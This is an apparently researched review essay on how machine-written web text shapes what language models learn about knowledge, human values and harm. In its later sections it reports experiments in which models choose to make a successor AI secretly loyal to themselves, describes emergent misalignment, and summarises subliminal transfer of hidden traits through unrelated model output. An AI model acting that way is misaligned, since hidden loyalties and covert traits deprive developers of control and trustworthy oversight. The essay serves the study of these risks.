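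Original text also remained useful. Models trained only on rephrased tutorials scored 12.3, compared with 14.3 for the mixture with original text, though for maths problems the difference was negligible. Every mixture tested, from 10% to 90% machine-written text, beat DCLM, and those with 60% to 80% did best.

*A Tale of Tails* offers a partial explanation for how a small model's text could improve on the human text it came from. In its theory, machine-written examples are almost as useful as human ones as long as the new model has trained on much less human text than the generator had, because the generator passes on some of what it learned from its far larger corpus. Once the new model has enough human text, more machine text adds little. The benefit in short experiments could therefore shrink in models that train on trillions of tokens. A larger generator, which presumably has learned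 more, made little difference in the experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, so the change of format must also matter.

### Why rephrased pages differ from spam

A corpus can contain 70% rephrased text and produce a better model, so the machine-written share alone is a poor measure of harm. Spam and rephrased text differ mainly in where their variety comes from. If a developer rephrases 10,000 different forum threads, each result contains the facts and odd cases from its source. If a marketer asks a chatbot for 10,000 articles on getting rid of slugs, most will repeat the few methods the chatbot is most likely to generate, so the articles will contain far less information than the rephrased threads, even at the same total length.

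Overly rigid instructions can also make rephrased text monotonous. Niklaus and colleagues compared 10,000 maths problems from each of several generators, and 7,619 of those from Qwen 3 began with the word "Problem". SmolLM2 followed instructions less closely. In a smaller sample, only 68% of its problems had a complete solution, compared with 100% for Qwen 3. Yet models learned more from SmolLM2's output, which the researchers attribute to its greater variety.

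Developers can also keep the originals of the pages they rephrase and discard a dataset that lowers test scores, whereas spammers have no reason to care what a model learns from their text. Rephrasing can even make poor sources useful. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality corpus with rephrased low-quality pages, the average score rose from 11.8 to 13.0.

Much of the machine-written web falls between the two. A gardener who asks a chatbot to tidy up their own explanation produces something close to a rephrased page. None of these experiments trained on machine-written pages as they occur in a crawl, so they don't show how that mixture affects a model.

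### Old ideas have an archive

Common Crawl's snapshots from before ChatGPT contain almost no text from modern language models, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading developers already have such data. As in the accumulation experiments, developers can keep this original text in every future corpus, however much machine text they add. Future models are therefore fairly unlikely to lose an idea that people discussed widely in 2015.

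An idea from 2026 has no such protection, because the earliest pages about it are already mixed with machine-written ones. Suppose gardeners on a small forum discover this year that a newly arrived species of slug ignores the usual bait. Last year's chatbots were trained on thousands of pages that recommend bait, and programs will use those chatbots to write thousands more. None of the new pages will mention the discovery unless a search or a user supplies it. A developer can't solve this by going back to the old archive, which contains only the old advice.

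The accumulation experiments do not cover this situation. They start with a fixed set of original data that contains everything the model is meant to learn, and later rounds add only machine text. The only case relevant to the slug discovery is the one in which new human data arrive in each round, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave that case to future work.

Developers would have to separate new human posts from new machine-written ones. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies a mathematical version of this problem, in which a generator's own past output is mixed into its training examples. Methods resembling data cleaning and watermarking (hidden marks in generated text) work in some settings and fail in others.

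Machine text could also help a new idea survive. If a developer's crawler finds a forum thread about the idea and a program rephrases the thread in four formats, the corpus will contain five documents about the idea instead of one. But the crawler must first be able to access the thread, and the thread must pass the developer's filters. Threads on small forums often fail to meet these conditions.

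### Dilution and displacement in training

Displacement leaves fewer human posts that could mention a new idea, while dilution leaves the same number but makes them a smaller share of all posts. In the table, one human post in 1,000 mentions the slug discovery, and no machine-written post does.

| Situation | Human posts | Machine-written posts | Mentions | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
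| Before | 100,000 | 0 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Dilution | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.05% |
| Displacement | 50,000 | 0 | 50 | 0.1% |
| Both | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50 | 0.05% |

If the developer trains on every post, the model still has the same 100 mentions to learn from after dilution. If the developer can use only 100,000 posts and picks them at random, the diluted corpus will contain about 50 mentions, just as if half the members had left. A perfect detector of machine text would let the developer undo the dilution, but it could not recover the human posts lost to displacement.

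How much dilution matters also depends on what the model has to learn. *A Tale of Tails* considers questions with one right answer and assumes machine text omits rare answers but gets the others right. Once there is enough human text, the error depends only on the number of human examples. With a typical distribution of rare items, halving that number raises the error by about 26%, while adding machine text has no lasting effect. The theory would underestimate the error for the slugs, because the machine-written pages contradict the discovery.

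Many predictions, such as whether the next reply in a thread will be kind or scornful, have no single right answer. For these, a model learns the frequencies in its corpus, so changing the share of machine-written text changes what it learns even if every human post is still there. *A Tale of Tails* acknowledges that its result does not fully carry over to this case. Dilution is therefore likely to affect a model's picture of how people behave more than its knowledge of facts, so it matters for what models learn about human values.

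Most of the training experiments change the amount of original text and its share together.

| Experiment | Original text in later rounds or mixtures | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues, nothing kept | None | Complete loss of human text |
| Shumailov and colleagues, some kept | A tenth of the original articles | Both |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues, accumulation | The same amount, as a falling share | Dilution |
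| *Strong Model Collapse*, theory | A growing amount, as a fixed share | Dilution |
| *A Tale of Tails*, Llama 2 | 2% of the training examples | Both |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 10% to 90% of a fixed total | Both, with selected machine text |

In the Llama 2 experiment, replacing 2% of the generated text with original Wikipedia text greatly reduced the damage. This suggests that small amounts of human text can help, but the 2% was a random sample of the same articles the process had started from.

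None of these experiments tests displacement alone. Researchers know in general that models trained on less data make more errors, but they usually remove the data at random, whereas real communities lose some kinds of post faster than others. Stack Overflow lost its easy questions fastest, and a support forum might mainly lose the members who used to answer newcomers. If those members wrote most of the patient replies, a corpus could lose nearly all its examples of that kind of help while shrinking by only a tenth. To measure the effect, researchers could train one model on a complete archive from before ChatGPT and another on the same archive without the types of post that have since disappeared.

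## What models learn about human values from community text

A language model learns from advice forums, comment sections and political arguments which judgements people make, how often they disagree and what reasons they give. Machine-written verdicts can change how often particular judgements, disagreements and reasons appear in that text. There is fairly good evidence that training text affects the values a model expresses, but most of that evidence comes from small models or later stages of training. Post-training can also override much of what a model learned before.

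### Predicting a verdict

Suppose someone asks a forum whether it was wrong to miss a sister's wedding for a marathon, and 70% of the replies say that it was. The replies contain clues about their writers, so a model can do better than always predict that overall frequency. If parents and childless people write equally often, and 90% of the parents but only half of the others condemn the runner, then

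p(condemns) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

When a reply begins "as a mother of three", the best prediction rises to 90%. Learning who tends to disagree with whom therefore improves the model's predictions. The model also has to predict the rest of each reply, so it learns which arguments usually accompany each verdict.

Pretrained models contain traces of this learning. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) searched models' internal activity for five themes that psychologists use to describe moral judgement, including care, loyalty and sanctity. Each theme already had its own recognisable pattern before post-training, which altered the patterns.

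### Knowing a value and acting on it

A model can accurately predict a scornful reply and still produce kind answers, much as a kind novelist can write a convincing bully. What a model has learned about people's values therefore doesn't by itself determine which values its answers express.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this distinction with 59 survey questions about economics. In one test, models answered as individual respondents, and the researchers compared the distribution of answers with that of the real survey. In the other, models gave the percentage of people who would choose each option. The pretrained version of Olmo 3 32B, the largest model, misplaced about 27% of the answers when answering as respondents, compared with 43% for the post-trained version. The post-trained version did better when giving percentages, with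 an error of 19% compared with 22% for the pretrained version.

So an assistant may be able to report that people disagree, yet give nearly the same answer every time it is asked to respond as one of them. The pretrained models weren't especially accurate either. Spreading the answers evenly over the four options would also have misplaced about 27% of them, although the pretrained models did better than an even spread on a measure that gives credit for near misses. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-training similarly worsened predictions of human behaviour across several model families. The average decline was small, but it grew over successive generations of the Qwen models.

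Post-training can also damage the knowledge itself. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism. The favoured side soon dominated the models' ordinary answers. With more training, the models also became worse at arguing for the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer expressed it. Refusals explained only a small share of the failures. A little extra training in recognising the two views restored much of the lost ability and left the models' usual answers mostly unchanged. Post-training for commercial assistants combines many aims, so it probably does less damage than this one-sided experiment.

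### Evidence that the source matters

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that partisan text can shift a model's political leanings, in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, right-leaning or centrist text from either Reddit or news sites, after removing posts that a classifier judged hateful. They then used each model's agreement with 62 political statements to score it on an economic scale and a social scale, each from −10 to 10.

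Left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most of the other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64, although the collections were about the same size. The models were trained on the partisan text last and by itself, which probably gave it more influence than it would have as a small part of a full corpus.

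More recent work compares whole corpora with the models trained on them. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified samples from the training data of three open model families. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents took a recognisable political side, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. In the post-training data, the ratio was between 4.5 and 6.3 to one. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data closely matched those in the models' answers, with an average correlation of 0.88.

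This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the pretraining corpora also correlated with one another, at 0.96 on average. A model's answers would therefore probably match another developer's corpus almost as well as the one it was trained on. As Ceron and colleagues acknowledge, their result does not show that changing the data would change the model.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* provides causal evidence because its researchers controlled the mixture of opinions. They chose survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed. They then trained three pretrained models on eleven mixtures, in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The models' answers were more lopsided than the training mixture when they answered directly, but stayed close to its proportions when they reasoned first.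 Their preferences also shifted on questions the training data had not covered, mainly as one group's share rose from 30% to 70%.

If pretraining works the same way, a modest change in a forum's balance of opinion could produce a larger change in a model's direct answers. But this experiment tested only post-training, and Feng and colleagues started from models that had already finished pretraining. A more direct test would pretrain identical models from scratch, with and without a particular forum's text.

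### Whose verdicts a forum records

Human posts on large English-language forums over-represent people who write English easily, have time to spare and like giving opinions. Someone who comments every day contributes hundreds of times as many verdicts as someone who comments once a year. Stoltz and colleagues observed that younger men wrote a disproportionate share of text on the web as a whole, but the membership of a single forum is harder to establish.

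Researchers often get moral verdicts from Am I the Asshole, a subreddit with more than 22 million subscribers where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 684,360 replies from the subreddit for *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, but could find the stated age or gender of only some of the commenters. The commenters also hear only one side of each conflict, which may be one reason most of them excuse the person asking.

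Collections of moral judgements that researchers assemble themselves can be just as narrow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one with 1.75 million judgements, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. A model can score well on such a collection and still poorly predict what people in Lagos or Jakarta think. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), 13 open models generally matched human judgements best in English, even when people made those judgements in another language.

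Models also have a moral slant. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than a human comparison group did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. Either the training text or post-training could have produced this pattern.

### A moral-advice forum with machine-written replies

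In this invented example, a woman asks a moral-advice forum whether she was wrong to refuse her brother a loan because he had never repaid the last one. Seventy percent of the human replies call her refusal acceptable, and 30% call it wrong. Programs then begin to post chatbot-written replies, 95% of which call the refusal acceptable.

Once machine-written posts make up 30% of the total, 1,000 replies contain 700 from people, split 490 to 210, and 300 from the chatbot, split 285 to 15. The observed split is now 775 to 225, or 77.5% to 22.5%, although no human member has changed their mind. Entropy measures how much disagreement is left:

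H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share that finds the refusal acceptable. It is 1 bit for an even split and zero when everyone agrees. Here it falls from 0.88 to 0.77 bits.

A model that learned the new frequencies would estimate a 22.5% chance that a person would condemn the refusal, when the true chance is 30%. The relative error is larger for a group. If ten relatives judge the case independently, the chance that all ten side with the woman is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, but the model would estimate 0.775¹⁰, or about 8%. An assistant built on the model might tell her that her family will probably support her and fail to prepare her for an argument.

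The gap of 25 percentage points between the invented chatbot and the human members is realistic, since it matches the average gap that Russo and colleagues found between people and GPT models on 1,618 real dilemmas. Models came close to the human split when nearly everyone agreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, the GPT models were off by about 34 points, often because they kept giving the same verdict, usually "acceptable". Some of the gap may come from the method, since people judged the original posts while the models judged shortened retellings.

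Models also give less varied reasons than people do. Russo and colleagues grouped the values mentioned by people and models into 60 categories. The ten most common categories accounted for 35% of the mentions in human replies and 82% in the models' replies. Autonomy alone made up 5.5% of human mentions and 22.3% of the models'. If 30% of a forum's replies came from such models, and every reply mentioned the same number of values, autonomy's share would nearly double, to about 10.5%. A model trained on the forum could treat most family quarrels as disputes about personal freedom, and give too little weight to concerns that people raised more often than the models did, such as including others or protecting children.

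A capable model could avoid some of these errors by predicting 95% approval after a polished opening and 70% after a clumsy one. This would work less well on posts that people wrote and a chatbot edited, because the style would no longer indicate whether the verdict is a person's or a chatbot's.

### Whether machines share one opinion

The example assumes that machine-written verdicts mostly agree with one another. The best-known evidence of such uniformity is in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). *Artificial Hivemind* compared more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, using 50 answers to each request from every model, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71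 and 0.82.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the study did not compare the models' answers with human ones. Most of the models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor, but people have done the same since antiquity. Two answers that express different ideas typically have a similarity of about 0.7 because they share a subject and a format. Some of the effect remains, since the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from paid participants, but did not use them as a human baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

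Most of the requests in this dispute were for creative writing or information, not moral verdicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) is more relevant because it tested four models on 2,939 posts from Am I the Asshole. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times in a row on 96% of the posts, and DeepSeek V3 on 87%. But when choosing from five possible verdicts, two different models agreed only 63% to 77% of the time. A 95/5 split is therefore realistic for one chatbot answering the same post repeatedly, but not for a forum whose members use several chatbots.

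The wording of a request also affects the verdict. Retelling a conflict from another point of view changed 24% of the verdicts. In a smaller sample that over-represented the less common verdicts, letting the models answer freely instead of choosing from a list changed 55%. Real users word their requests in many ways, so machine-written replies on a forum may vary more than one model's answers do in repeated tests.

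The table shows how these differences would affect the loan example. In every case with machine-written replies, they make up 30% of the total.

| Machine-written replies | Machine split, acceptable to wrong | Observed split | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70 to 30 | 0.88 bits |
| One chatbot that sides with the human majority | 95 to 5 | 77.5 to 22.5 | 0.77 bits |
| Several chatbots that disagree | 75 to 25 | 71.5 to 28.5 | 0.86 bits |
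| One chatbot that sides with the human minority | 5 to 95 | 50.5 to 49.5 | 1.00 bits |

Machine-written verdicts can therefore make a disagreement look smaller or larger than it is. Some of these errors would cancel out in the forum's totals across thousands of dilemmas, but a model trained on the forum would still misjudge the individual cases.

Combining several models only partly reproduces the variety of human opinion. When Russo and colleagues pooled verdicts from the ten models they tested, the average gap between how the models' verdicts split and how people's did was 22 points, compared with 25 for the best single models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, earlier research on self-driving-car dilemmas found a similar pattern, in which models gave almost fixed answers where people's preferences were more graded.

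### Whether post-training makes this irrelevant

Most users only see models that have been post-trained. If post-training determines the values that an assistant expresses, the balance of opinion on forums might matter little to these users. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this objection. It tracked how four pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models answered 550 questions during post-training. The questions covered 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and were based on questions people had asked chatbots. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

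The first stage, training on example dialogues, changed the answers quickly. In WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with a chatbot, 72% of the relevant examples were neutral. Training the smallest Llama model on it raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, another dataset, whose examples are mostly supportive, made it more supportive.

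The next stage, training on pairs of better and worse answers, hardly changed the models' stances. In the standard datasets, both answers in a pair usually took the same position and differed mainly in style. When Bhatia and colleagues created pairs with opposite positions, one common training method changed the models' stances substantially, while another hardly did.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) also supports the objection. It examined which moral verdicts a model abandons when a user pushes back. Models with the same pretrained base but different post-training abandoned different verdicts, and the base was the least useful predictor of which verdicts a model would abandon. The base mattered more for models that had not gone through the training stage with example dialogues.

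However, Bhatia and colleagues deliberately did not vary the pretraining corpus, so their results can't show how much it would have mattered. They also asked about contested public issues, which post-training data are fairly likely to cover. A quarrel about an unpaid loan may resemble nothing in those data, so an assistant might rely more on what it learned in pretraining. The neutral stance in WildChat came from GPT models, which wrote the chatbot's side of the conversations, so the experiment also shows how one model's stance can pass to another through text.

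Some differences between pretrained models survive post-training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, researchers built reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and settings. The difference in values narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Removing most of it took around 100,000 pairs of answers, and reward models based on Qwen still differed from the other two after that much training. In an earlier pair of reward models, which one developer had trained on the same data, one gave its highest score for "the greatest thing ever" to "freedom" and the other to "love". Since reward models score answers during post-training, a bias from pretraining can affect the stage that developers use to correct it.

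The type of post-training also affects whether a model keeps the values it learned earlier. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) started with models that had learned compassion for animals between pretraining and post-training. Later training in general helpfulness weakened that compassion, while training in programming preserved it. Values learned from community text may therefore survive best when post-training covers unrelated subjects.

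### A more civil record, with more people in it

Machine-written text could also improve what models learn from forums. Machine-written comments on Reddit seem to express more gratitude than human ones and, in discussion communities, contain less conflict. Training on more of these comments could help a developer who wants an assistant to stay calm in an argument, even if it makes the model worse at predicting how angry people will be.

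Chatbots can also help people join discussions when they would otherwise stay silent, for instance because they don't write English well. Suppose the loan question has 1,000 human replies, 700 of which find the refusal acceptable. A translation tool allows 200 more people to reply, and 120 of them say the refusal is wrong because they come from places where refusing a brother is considered a serious wrong. The split becomes 780 to 420, or 65% to 35%, and the entropy rises from 0.88 to 0.93 bits. If the tool is a language model, all 200 new replies count as machine-written, but each contains a person's own verdict. A developer who removed them would make the corpus less representative of human opinion.

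Some people on a forum use a chatbot to express a verdict they have already reached, and others let it choose the verdict. That difference matters most for the forum's record of human values, but a detector score doesn't show which happened.

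## What models learn about harmful behaviour from community text

Small models trained on some abusive forum posts produced more abuse at first, but less than other models after researchers corrected them. If machine-written spam crowds out such posts, later models could become worse at recognising abuse even though their training text is more polite. Researchers have also tested what models learn from low-quality tweets, from stories about AI systems and from hidden traits in other models' output. None of these researchers trained a model on text from a community flooded with machine-written posts.

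### Learning from abuse

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about one billion parameters on C4, a filtered web corpus, and added posts from 4chan's /pol/ board. They kept the C4 text at about 20 billion tokens and raised 4chan's share of the total from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models on each mixture.

Their hypothesis concerns how a model represents concepts. As it reads, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a concept such as toxicity (rude, hateful or threatening language) corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of those numbers. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

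E(i) = maxⱼ |vᵢ · vⱼ|,

where vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1 and j runs over all the other concepts. If toxicity overlaps with slang by 0.8, pushing a model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from slang. In a toy model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, a rare pattern was more entangled than the others. It became less so as the researchers added examples of it.

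They looked for the same effect in the larger models using probes, which are simple classifiers that try to detect a concept from a model's activations alone. Probes for toxicity were on average only about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the one with none. But the model with 4chan text also had more components in which the probes did especially well. Those components are the useful ones for steering, which means shifting the activations away from a concept while the model writes.

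The table shows the average toxicity of the models' output, scored from 0 to 100 by an automated tool. The models in the last two rows had standard forms of post-training.

| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Training on example dialogues | 39.3 | 37.6 |
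| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The strong steering that produced the 2.6 damaged the 4chan model's general ability to predict text more than it damaged the clean model's. Weak steering did little damage and still made the 4chan model less toxic than the strongly steered clean model, although the latter did better on a second set of prompts. The last row is probably the most relevant to commercial assistants, since many developers train on such pairs. Training on example dialogues gave a benefit of less than two points.

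The models were tiny by current standards and scored only 31% to 33% on a general knowledge test where guessing gives 25%. Besides being more hostile than C4 text, posts from /pol/ are short, full of slang and written in reply to other people, so some of the benefit may come from seeing real arguments. Li and colleagues also tested an automated attack that searches for prompts a model will wrongly obey. It succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts with the strongly steered clean model and 38.5% with the 4chan model, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

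### What bland spam would crowd out

If programs fill a quarrelsome forum with advertisements and pleasantries, a sample of its posts will contain fewer insults. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a model pretrained on that sample would be more polite before post-training but harder to correct with it. After training on pairs of answers, toxicity was 33.9 when the 4chan share was 5% and 27.5 when it was 10%. After training on example dialogues, the two barely differed, at 38.4 and 37.6.

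In this experiment, however, lowering the share of 4chan text also lowered the number of 4chan posts, whereas spam dilutes human posts without removing any. The theory of entanglement suggests that the share matters, because a concept competes for space with everything else the model has to represent, but Li and colleagues did not test the effect of the share separately from that of the number of posts.

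Real corpora also contain far less imageboard text than these mixtures did, so the text at risk is mostly milder, such as an argument in which one member insults another and a third objects. The objection may be as useful to a model as the insult, because it shows that people consider the remark insulting.

### Filtering out abuse and filtering out knowledge

A second experiment supports the idea that models need to see how people talk about harm. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (*Safety Pretraining*, 2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and scored web pages from 0 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). After pretraining, they gave each model ordinary safety training and then a little training in school mathematics. The mathematics training matters because teaching a model something harmless can weaken its refusals. They then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

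| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus harmful pages rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the models slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Marking harmful passages with a warning label during pretraining, and steering the model away from text likely to need that label, reduced the figure further, to 8.4%. A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), found that adding safety data at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through helped ordinary generation.

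A language model wrote the additional text, so machine-written text can improve how a model responds to harm. In one example, the language model rewrote a web page showing a postcard of a lynching as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The rewritten page still covers the lynching, but a model would learn nothing about the lynching from an advertisement that replaced the page in the corpus.

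Filtering works much better for specialist knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats and pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. Their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. The models then scored no better than chance on one version of a test of knowledge about biological threats, and their unrelated abilities were not noticeably worse. They still lacked most of this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the subject. But the models could use the information when a prompt contained it, so filtering offers little protection if a chatbot can look up the same facts.

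O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in what the filter is meant to prevent. Rudeness requires no special knowledge, and a model can pick it up from almost any large body of text. But a precise scientific fact may appear in only a few documents, and a model that has never seen them can't easily reconstruct it. This hypothesis fits several experiments, but nobody has yet compared the two kinds of filter in otherwise identical models. O'Brien and colleagues did retest one of Maini's filtered models and found that it was not consistently better than unfiltered ones at resisting further harmful training.

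Later work refined the filters for knowledge by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, which does less damage to other abilities and works better as models grow, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes broader filters that remove sexual content and unnecessary personal data before pretraining. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers share filters for material that none of them wants, such as weapons protocols.

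Flooding a forum with spam is unlikely to have the same effect as these knowledge filters, because hazardous technical facts come mostly from scientific papers and similar documents, which remain available however much spam the forum receives. If spam removes anything, it is more likely to be the everyday hostility that teaches models to recognise abuse.

### Short, popular tweets

People also worry that low-quality posts of any kind will make models worse. Xing, Hong and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), using four already-trained assistant models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They continued training each model on 1.22 million tokens of tweets from 2021 to 2023, then briefly trained it on example dialogues.

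They defined junk in two ways. The first was based on engagement. Junk tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, quotes and replies, while the comparison tweets had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. The second was based on content, and a language model picked out clickbait, conspiracy theories and similar material. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B with the first definition. A higher risk score means more harmful answers to dangerous requests.

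| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Before the tweets | After long, ignored tweets | After short, popular tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions with step-by-step reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding and using information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Risk score | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy on a personality test | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |

The model made most of its reasoning errors because it answered without thinking first, which is a natural thing to learn from tweets. Even training on 50,000 example dialogues, with nearly five times as many tokens as the junk, did not fully repair the damage. The model still scored 17 points below its original score on the science questions and 17 points above its original risk score.

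The evidence that junk makes models harmful is weaker than it appears in the table. Even the ignored tweets raised the psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7, so much of the increase seen with junk came from training on tweets of any kind. Under the second definition of junk, the risk score was 84.4 after junk and 83.8 after high-quality tweets. When Xing and colleagues separated length from popularity, short tweets raised the risk score by 29 points compared with long ones, while popular tweets raised it by only 6 points compared with ignored ones. The model may have become less likely to write careful refusals without learning anything about values from the tweets' content.

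The risk score also depended on the amount of junk. It was almost the same with 20% short, popular tweets in the mixture as with none, but rose to 89 at 50%. These percentages do not apply to pretraining, where tweets would be a small part of a far larger corpus and post-training would follow.

Much machine-written text also differs from this junk because it is long, fluent and complete. A long chatbot-written post with no likes would have met the length and engagement criteria for Xing and colleagues' comparison group. Their experiment is therefore better evidence about viral human posts than about machine-written ones.

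### Stories about AI systems

Models also learn from web text what AI systems are like. Marks and colleagues suspected this when Claude Opus 4 gave making paperclips as its secret goal, and Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested it directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced important decisions and behaved badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

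They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The added documents covered scenarios from the first set of questions in the table but not from the second.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, scenarios in the added documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
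|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The good stories had a much larger effect than the bad ones, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains plenty of bad ones. Adding the good stories also worked better than removing discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of their good stories the AI considers the harmful option and rejects it, so the model learns about the temptation as well as the right choice. Maini's rewritten pages may have helped for a similar reason.

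Much of the difference survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful and harmless, the model with good stories chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one with ordinary text. However, the model with bad stories also chose badly less often than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training, as Li and colleagues found for toxicity. But bad stories added only late in pretraining could leave a lasting increase in bad choices.

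Timing mattered less for the good stories. After post-training, models made bad choices 15.2% of the time if the stories appeared only in the last 1% of pretraining, compared with 13.2% if they appeared throughout. Developers can therefore train an existing model on such text, but a small amount of text late in pretraining can also have a large influence. The good stories lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four points.

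Choosing between two written options is a simple test, and a model that picks the better-behaved option may not act that way when it has tools and a long task. The researchers trained each model only once, and their post-training left out several methods that leading developers use. The good stories also did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general.

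Even so, this is the clearest evidence that machine-written pretraining text can change how a later model behaves, since language models wrote all the added documents. But the researchers added nearly 15 million documents on a single subject. In a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, like K2-Horizon's, 1% would be 220 billion tokens, and Tice and colleagues say that nobody knows whether the share or the absolute number matters. A chatbot's reply about slug pellets, posted under a human name, contains no information about how AI systems behave. Machine-written posts would have this effect mainly on forums that discuss AI, or if they were openly machine-written.

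### Traits hidden in model output

A model might also pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the basic experiment. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers and train a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then becomes more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

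A trait usually passes from teacher to student only if both are built on the same base model. As a simplified example, suppose that the internal change that makes "cat" more likely in one model also makes the digit 7 slightly more likely. A teacher that prefers cats will then write a few extra 7s. A student with the same internal connections can learn to write extra 7s through the same change, which also makes it prefer cats. In a model with different connections, extra 7s might be unrelated to cats. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports an explanation of this kind, tracing the weak transfer between different models to parts of the teacher's internal direction that are specific to each model.

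Experiments have given conflicting results on how strictly this transfer requires a shared base model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher wrote a million number sequences. Students built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of their answers after training on the sequences, while a student built on Llama went from never naming cats to naming them in only a few per cent. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a teacher's skill at counting letters passed to a student with the same base but not to one with a different base. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between small models that had started from different random values and trained on different corpora.

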